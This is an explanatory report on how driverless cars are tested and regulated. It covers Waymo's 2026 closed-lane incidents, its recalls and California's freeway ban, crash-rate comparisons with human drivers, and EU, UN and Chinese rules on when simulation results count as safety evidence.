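Suppose engineers test five speeds from 25 to 45 mph and five water depths from 5 to 60 centimetres, with still or flowing water, by day or by night. A single generated scene covers at most one of the resulting 100 scenarios. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph but 27 metres from 40 mph, so at the higher speed it has to estimate the depth from much further away.

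The depth of floodwater is harder to simulate than its appearance. A video of a flooded street shows only the surface, so the water may have no definite depth, and the tester can't tell whether the car should have stopped. Engineers would need to set the depth themselves and model how the water pushes on the car.

They also have to choose a pass mark. A car that stopped for every puddle would block traffic whenever it rained, and other drivers might hit it from behind. If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 0.1%. Slowing down is a sensible first step because it gives the software more time to judge the depth, but the car has to stop if the depth is still in doubt.

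### Onto the freeway and off again

Waymo gave its first driverless freeway rides to employees. It began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Cars travel faster on freeways than on city streets, and only a line of cones may separate road workers from traffic.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of events up to June. For later events, this section relies on the California DMV and on press accounts of the November recalls, chiefly Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

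| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times | From 20 April, Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles planned closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | – | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
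| 16 to 29 June | – | Waymo installs new software, and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Waymo narrows its freeway operation on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Waymo adds further limits on 10 and 11 November |
| 11 November | – | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 19 November | – | Waymo files two more recalls |

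Waymo gave two explanations for the spring failures. Sometimes the software didn't recognise the roadworks. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, so a car might enter a closed lane to avoid it. Better detection would not fix the second problem, so the June update changed the software's priorities as well as its detection. It also made cars slow down when they might be among roadworks. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help.

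Some of these cars carried passengers. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May the robotaxi he was riding in sped up past construction signs and lights, with police behind it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

The DMV based its November order on two incidents, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In the second, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action in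 response to the May incidents. Waymo said the freeway construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway service in its other markets too, but kept driving on ordinary streets.

### An officer hidden by traffic

One of the two recalls filed on 19 November covers closed freeway lanes, and its only remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers police officers directing traffic by hand. Rivers, who cites the recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles for each. The Machine Record mentions a press report of 3,871, which is the figure in the June filing and was probably carried over by mistake. The same cars appear in several recalls, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

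The hand-signal recall followed a collision in May. Tiền Phong reported that a Waymo car stopped at a junction on an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the order to stop but did not keep following it once the officer was out of sight.

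Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the collision to 8 May and the start of the update to mid-September. If those dates are right, cars with the fault were in service for at least four months after the collision.

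A recall in December 2025 involved the same kind of error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A test that ended when the car stopped would have passed the software in both situations. The simulation has to continue until the officer waves the car on or the bus drives away, and it should include moments when the officer or bus is hidden from the car's sensors.

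### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The best independent evidence on Waymo's crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crash reports to the federal government with state databases of crashes reported to the police. The two sources follow different reporting rules, so the researchers used crash descriptions to keep only the Waymo crashes that a person would typically have reported. They warn that this method will not be sustainable as fleets grow.

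Waymo publishes its own comparison of its injury crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers. Its figures cover 170 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 | 170 million |
| Comparison group | 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four cities and years | Waymo's benchmark for human drivers |
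| All crashes a person would typically report | 68% fewer | – |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer | 83% fewer (111, against 645 expected) |

The two results for injuries are close, although different people chose the methods and the comparison groups. Allowing only for chance, Waymo's reduction could be anywhere from 79% to 86%. Both studies compare Waymo with human drivers in general, including those who are drunk or tired, which is a lower standard than the attentive model driver in Waymo's own tests. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that the lower rate held in three of the four cities in the IIHS study, but not in Austin.

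The figures for particular types of crash are less certain because the numbers are small. Waymo had 5 injury crashes with pedestrians where it expected 66 from human drivers, so it claims to be 13 times safer. With only five crashes, the true factor could be anywhere from about 6 to 41. More than half of Waymo's 111 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. In most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle therefore probably hit the Waymo car, though needless braking may have contributed to some.

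Neither record covers enough miles to settle the question of deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that doing so would take 275 million miles even with no deaths, and 170 million is well short of that. The IIHS data also end nearly a year before Waymo opened freeway rides in California to the public, so they contain little evidence about that stage.

Raw counts can also mislead in the other direction, by making risk appear to grow. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but the number per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

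### How one defect reaches every car

Human drivers make mistakes largely independently of one another, whereas Waymo's cars run much the same software. Suppose 100 human taxi drivers pass a different set of roadworks every night, and each has a 1% chance of entering the closed lane. On average, one driver enters it each night, and five or more do so on only about one night in 300.

Suppose 100 driverless cars share software that misreads one arrangement of cones in every 100 and makes no other mistakes. The average is still one entry a night. But on 99 nights out of 100 no car enters the closed lane, and on the other night all 100 do, so workers who could have coped with one stray car would face 100.

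Twelve of the 13 Waymo incidents happened on two days, with five of the six Phoenix incidents on one day and all seven Bay Area incidents on another. The recall report doesn't include the number of Waymo cars that passed the same closures correctly.

A large fleet's miles are weaker evidence when many cars encounter the same conditions. The formula for a clean record (3/*n*) assumes that each mile is independent of the others, but 100 cars passing the same cones are closer to one test than to 100. A fleet can drive millions of miles on familiar roads and provide little evidence about how it would handle an arrangement of cones it hasn't encountered.

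A low crash rate does not rule out such a defect, because closed lanes make up a tiny share of all driving. Waymo reported 13 closed-lane incidents in spring and 11 in autumn. None caused a collision, so none count in the crash statistics. Even if all 24 had injured somebody, Waymo's total would rise only from 111 to 135, still 79% below its benchmark, yet one car driving at speed into a road crew could kill several people.

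Streetsblog USA similarly points out that driverless cars can block emergency crews or pass school buses without crashing. Regulators therefore need to count these events separately from crashes.

Shared software also lets a company quickly change how a whole fleet drives. Waymo applied its flood limits to all 3,791 cars on the day of the San Antonio incident, faster than anyone could change the habits of that many human drivers.

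### Quick to leave, too quick to return

Waymo scaled back much faster than Cruise, whose cars stayed on the road without supervisors for three weeks after the dragging. Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after the second group of incidents in Phoenix, and a day after those in the Bay Area. Its own committee made both decisions before any regulator intervened. However, the committee didn't begin its review until nine days after the first Phoenix incident.

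Luck also played a part, since the three cars that drove into floodwater happened to be empty. The recall report doesn't suggest that Waymo had kept passengers out of them because of the weather.

The freeway faults emerged late, with the first incident in the June recall report coming five months after the public opening in California. Employee rides could have exposed the fault earlier only if they had passed enough unusual closures, and a small group of riders passes few. But engineers could have found this kind of problem without a large fleet by testing many different cone arrangements on a closed track or in simulation.

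Staging worked worst when Waymo had to decide whether a fix was good enough. Its changes after the Phoenix incidents did not prevent those in the Bay Area, and the June software did not prevent the autumn incidents. Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed its freeway operation. The Atlanta car drove into floodwater a month after the flood limits took effect. In November NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's school-bus update had failed, because most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had installed the update.

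Waymo itself decided when to return to the freeways in June. In California, the DMV will decide next time, after reviewing evidence that the cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo can still test on freeways there with a specialist behind the wheel, so freeway driving has gone back to the supervised stage.

The number of different roadwork closures the cars have passed is a better measure of readiness than freeway miles, because most of those miles contain no roadworks. If the cars pass 300 different closures without the software trying to enter a closed lane, the failure rate is below 1% per closure, with 95% confidence. Even that record would be too short, because a fleet that met 50 different closures a day could still fail at one every two days.

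## Rules that decide when simulation counts as evidence

Before Waymo's driverless cars return to California's freeways, state officials have to judge whether the cars can cope with roadworks. A company can stage only a limited number of lane closures on a track, so it will want to count simulated ones as evidence too. The European Union has had written rules since 2022 on when an authority may accept simulation results.

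In the EU, a manufacturer needs official approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves without supervision in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. A national authority checks the manufacturer's safety argument, audits how the company manages safety, and carries out or witnesses tests on a track and on the road. Manufacturers can use simulation to supplement these tests, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but not to replace them.

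The regulation sets minimum standards for some scenarios. In towns and on rural roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact.

The regulation suggests a limit for overall safety of one death in 10 million hours of operation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this is only an example and that manufacturers define their own criteria. Confirming that limit would take 30 million hours without a death, by the formula for a clean record (3/*n*). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, so manufacturers can't rely on driving alone.

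### A simulated braking test, step by step

A manufacturer might use a simulator to test the case of the child behind the parked cars. In an invented example, the simulated car is travelling at 40 km/h when the child appears 13 metres ahead. It takes 0.5 seconds to react, brakes at 7 metres per second squared and hits the child at 16 km/h. This 24 km/h reduction meets the minimum for a hidden pedestrian. Whether the result counts as evidence depends on an assessment of the simulator's credibility.

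The manufacturer has to state the simulator's purpose and limits. For example, a simulator might cover braking for pedestrians at 20 to 50 km/h, in daylight, on dry roads. The manufacturer also considers how much harm an error in the simulator could cause. A simulator used to test whether a car brakes in time needs a full assessment, while one with no influence on safety may need none. The authority then accepts results only within the limits that the assessment supports, so it would not accept results from the simulator in this example as evidence of how the car brakes at night.

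The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulator that it used for approval, trace each result to the version and settings that produced it, and document its data and its staff's training. If engineers later correct an error in the tyre model, they can identify the results it affected. For simulations with random elements, the manufacturer must measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly, which would help engineers investigate flaky tests like those in CARLA.

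Verification checks that the program correctly performs the calculations its designers intended. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulator that updates positions every tenth of a second could misplace the impact by about a metre. Engineers can repeat the test with shorter time steps until the result stops changing. They also vary each input to see which ones affect the result most. In this example, reacting a tenth of a second later raises the impact speed from 16 to 21 km/h, enough to turn a pass into a failure.

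To validate a simulator, engineers run a scenario on a track with a real car and a dummy child, reproduce the same conditions in the simulator, and compare the results. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes earlier work that validated simulations of an automated speed controller in this way. But that work bypassed the car's sensors, so the comparison could not show whether the car would have detected an obstacle. Euro NCAP also lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in its virtual crash-avoidance tests. A simulator built on that assumption can provide evidence about braking, but not about how soon the car detects a child.

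Finally, the manufacturer has to estimate the uncertainty in its results. Suppose the track runs show that the real car takes 0.5 to 0.6 seconds to react and brakes at 6.5 to 7 metres per second squared. The original simulation used the most favourable value of each.

| Reaction time | Braking (m/s²) | Impact speed | Speed lost | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7 | 16 km/h | 24 km/h | Yes |
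| 0.5 s | 6.5 | 19 km/h | 21 km/h | Yes |
| 0.6 s | 7 | 21 km/h | 19 km/h | No |
| 0.6 s | 6.5 | 23 km/h | 17 km/h | No |

The simulated pass is therefore not good evidence that the real car meets the minimum. More track runs would narrow the range if poor measurements caused it, but not if the car's reaction time really varies. In that case, the manufacturer needs a safety margin. If the car approached the parked cars at 35 km/h, even the worst combination would cause an impact at only 4 km/h. The regulation separately requires cars to anticipate hidden pedestrians, so a manufacturer can't justify a fast approach just by showing that the car meets the minimum.

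### What the procedure leaves to the manufacturer

The regulation sets no numerical limit on how far simulated and real results may differ. The manufacturer chooses the measures, the tolerance and the validation scenarios, and has to justify them to the authority. The authority can run its own physical tests, but it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff's expertise with its own. Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same simulator.

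Manufacturers must validate the simulator in enough scenarios to expect it to work equally well in others. This is hard to establish, because a simulator can match average results closely and still miss a small change that causes a failure, as some world models did with robot arms. SureSim uses paired runs to correct simulated results statistically, but the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to do this.

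Learned simulators are also harder to assess than physics simulators. An engineer can vary the tyre grip in a physics simulator and check whether stopping distances change as expected. A learned simulator may have no separate setting for grip, and correct code doesn't guarantee that it has learned correct physics. Most of the evidence for it would have to come from comparisons with real events, including failures.

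### Six methods in the UN's rules

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first, UN Regulation No. 185, sets common requirements for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries with other systems can use the second, a global technical regulation, as a basis for national rules.

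Under the global technical regulation, manufacturers must run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles after release, and test them in simulation, on tracks and on roads. They must also present a safety case showing that the automated driving system can handle the whole driving task, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation No. 185 also combines a safety case with a safety management system.

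The UN approach grew out of a set of methods that Siemens lists as track tests, road tests, audits, virtual tests and monitoring in service. A catalogue of scenarios gives testers a common starting point. The child's crossing shows why they need several methods:

| Method | What it can add | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Makes sure somebody tests a hidden pedestrian | Situations nobody listed |
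| Simulation | Thousands of speeds, distances and hiding places | Errors in the simulator |
| Track test | The real car's sensors and brakes | Most variations, and real children's behaviour |
| Road test | Ordinary traffic and streets | Rare events, which may not occur during the test |
| Audit | Whether the company investigates failures and controls software changes | Faults that good procedures fail to catch |
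| Monitoring in service | Failures nobody expected | The chance to prevent the first one |

The methods work best when testers use one to check another, as Waymo does when it compares its simulator with track runs. Six methods provide much less protection if they all depend on the same incomplete list.

At a WP.29 session in March 2026, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That makes the rules easier to apply to different kinds of vehicle, but it also makes the result depend more on the quality of each audit. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. The working group on automated driving has asked for three more years to deal with remaining issues, according to a May document from GlobalAutoRegs.

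### China, the United States and the next stage

China published GB 44721-2026, its mandatory standard for autonomous driving systems, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 automation, where a person must take over when the system issues a takeover request, and level 4, where the system needs no one to take over within its operational design domain.

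In March, before the standard's final publication, IGARR's *China* (2026) described it as combining an assessment of the manufacturer's safety case with conformity tests. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. China has separate guidance on some uses of simulation. The China Road Traffic Safety Association's *智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统道路通行规定符合性模拟仿真测试方法及要求* (2025), a draft standard for testing whether cars obey traffic rules, includes an annex on the credibility of simulators. Baidu, which operates driverless taxis, helped draft the final version.

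The United States has no equivalent approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act later if it finds a defect. In July 2026 the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to an opinion article in Streetsblog USA. The United States helped lead work on the UN's global technical regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so the new standards could draw on it.

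| | Who judges the evidence before sale or release | Simulation | Staged road tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national approval authority | Counts after a credibility assessment, but can't replace required physical tests | No minimum mileage, but a limit on vehicle numbers for most uses |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Authorities in countries that apply it | One of several test methods | Road tests and monitoring after release |
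| China | Authorities assess the safety case and conformity tests | Separate guidance covers simulated traffic-rule tests | Local rules divide road trials into stages |
| United States | The manufacturer, at federal level | No federal performance standard for automated driving yet | State rules, such as California's permits |

The stages in China can resemble California's. Xiamen's draft rules, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* (2026), distinguish road testing, trial trips with passengers or goods, and trial commercial operation. These stages control exposure, while GB 44721-2026 sets requirements for the vehicle.

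The EU limits exposure mainly by capping the number of vehicles. Most fully automated vehicles qualify only under a scheme that allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. If 1,500 cars each ran for 12 hours a day, they would run for about 6.6 million hours a year, so they would need more than four and a half years without a death to support the suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours.

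In March 2026 the Commission decided to lift the cap first for cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path. This collision rule is stricter than the one for hidden pedestrians on the road, but easier to meet at low speed.

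### Ten billion miles and no measure of coverage

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, doubts that companies have a scientific way to prove a driverless taxi safe. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview published on 24 October 2026, Xiao (2026) asked him about American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis replied that such claims have no technical validity unless companies connect the simulated miles to real driving and disclose the weather, roads and vehicle settings they used.

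Under the formula for a clean record, ten billion simulated miles without a death would put the upper limit on the death rate at 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 36 times lower than the American rate in 2013. That limit is valid only if the simulated miles represent real driving and the simulator gets every outcome right. Repeating one easy journey a billion times could produce the same total without representing real driving.

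Sifakis's more fundamental objection is that nobody has a coverage criterion for driverless cars, a way to show that tests have included every possible dangerous situation. In conventional software, engineers can check whether their tests have exercised every branch of a program. A neural network may perform the same sequence of calculations on every image, so running all its code reveals little about which situations it can handle. Kim and colleagues, however, could use a form of coverage to test Apollo's planner because its code contained distinct driving situations.

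Breaking driving into parts makes testing easier, but only up to a point. Sifakis estimates that a driverless car uses about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, which engineers can test separately before testing combinations. Fifteen manoeuvres can form 3,375 sequences of three and about 760,000 sequences of five, even without varying the weather or traffic. Some of these sequences make no sense, but there are still too many sensible ones to test on a track.

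He thinks China's approach of writing rules and testing compliance is better than relying on American companies' own statistics. He is also the chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to operate 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, so he has a stake in how people judge the industry. His argument about coverage doesn't depend on that stake.

Comparing the EU's scenario lists with failures on American roads shows how much a catalogue can help:

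| Failure | Situation in the EU's lists? | Would the listed test probably expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's car did not allow for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo's cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Yes, roadworks with signs and cones | Only with a suitable arrangement of cones |
| A Waymo car set off after traffic hid the officer who had stopped it | Partly, an officer's instruction to stop | Not if the test ended when the car stopped |
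| Waymo's cars entered floodwater | No | No |
| Cruise's car moved with a person underneath | No | No |

Manufacturers must add any other critical situations they can reasonably foresee. Floods in Texas are foreseeable, so an authority could reject a safety argument that left them out. The possibility of a person being trapped under a car is easier to overlook. The EU rules require a car to aim to stop after a crash and perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", but Cruise's attempt to pull over with a person trapped underneath was itself such a manoeuvre.

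The regulation requires "sufficient test coverage" but doesn't define how much is sufficient. Authorities can check whether tests cover the scenarios in a catalogue, but this doesn't show that the catalogue contains every danger. Sifakis's objection therefore applies to these catalogues too. To answer it, GB 44721-2026 would need a measure of completeness as well as compliance tests.

### Arguing for safety with gaps in the list

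A safety case doesn't need complete coverage if it shows that the remaining risk is small, as in the ISO 21448 procedure. Showing this requires an estimate of how often unknown dangers will occur, and a safe response to situations the car doesn't recognize.

The rate at which testers discover new kinds of danger provides one estimate. If a fleet records a series of dangerous encounters, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is approximately

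number of kinds recorded exactly once / total number of encounters

The Good–Turing estimate of how many future encounters will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 dangerous encounters, and 30 kinds have occurred exactly once. About 1.5% of future dangerous encounters should then be of a new kind. If the cars have one dangerous encounter every 10,000 miles, they should meet a new kind about once every 670,000 miles.

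If the car's response to unfamiliar situations fails to prevent an injury one time in 100, those situations will cause an injury about once every 67 million miles. That is about 2% of the reported injury rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. A company could reasonably release a car with this risk, even though its engineers could not name the remaining dangers.

This estimate answers the claim that a safety argument requires complete coverage, but the encounters behind it have to come from real driving, because simulated miles can't show how often the simulator omits something. The estimate also assumes that future roads resemble past ones, so it could be far too low after a move to a new city or onto freeways. It also depends on how testers define a "kind" of situation, because if they treat every roadwork closure as the same kind, they won't count an unfamiliar arrangement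 of cones as new.

The one-in-100 failure rate needs its own evidence, which is hard to collect for situations nobody has anticipated. Testers can approximate such situations by having some engineers invent scenarios that the developers have not seen, then measure how often the car responds safely.

In Europe, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and show in an annual report that their cars perform consistently with the pre-release safety assessment. Manufacturers can give the annual data as totals per hour or kilometre. Authorities would also need the number of encounters of each kind to calculate how often new dangers are still appearing.
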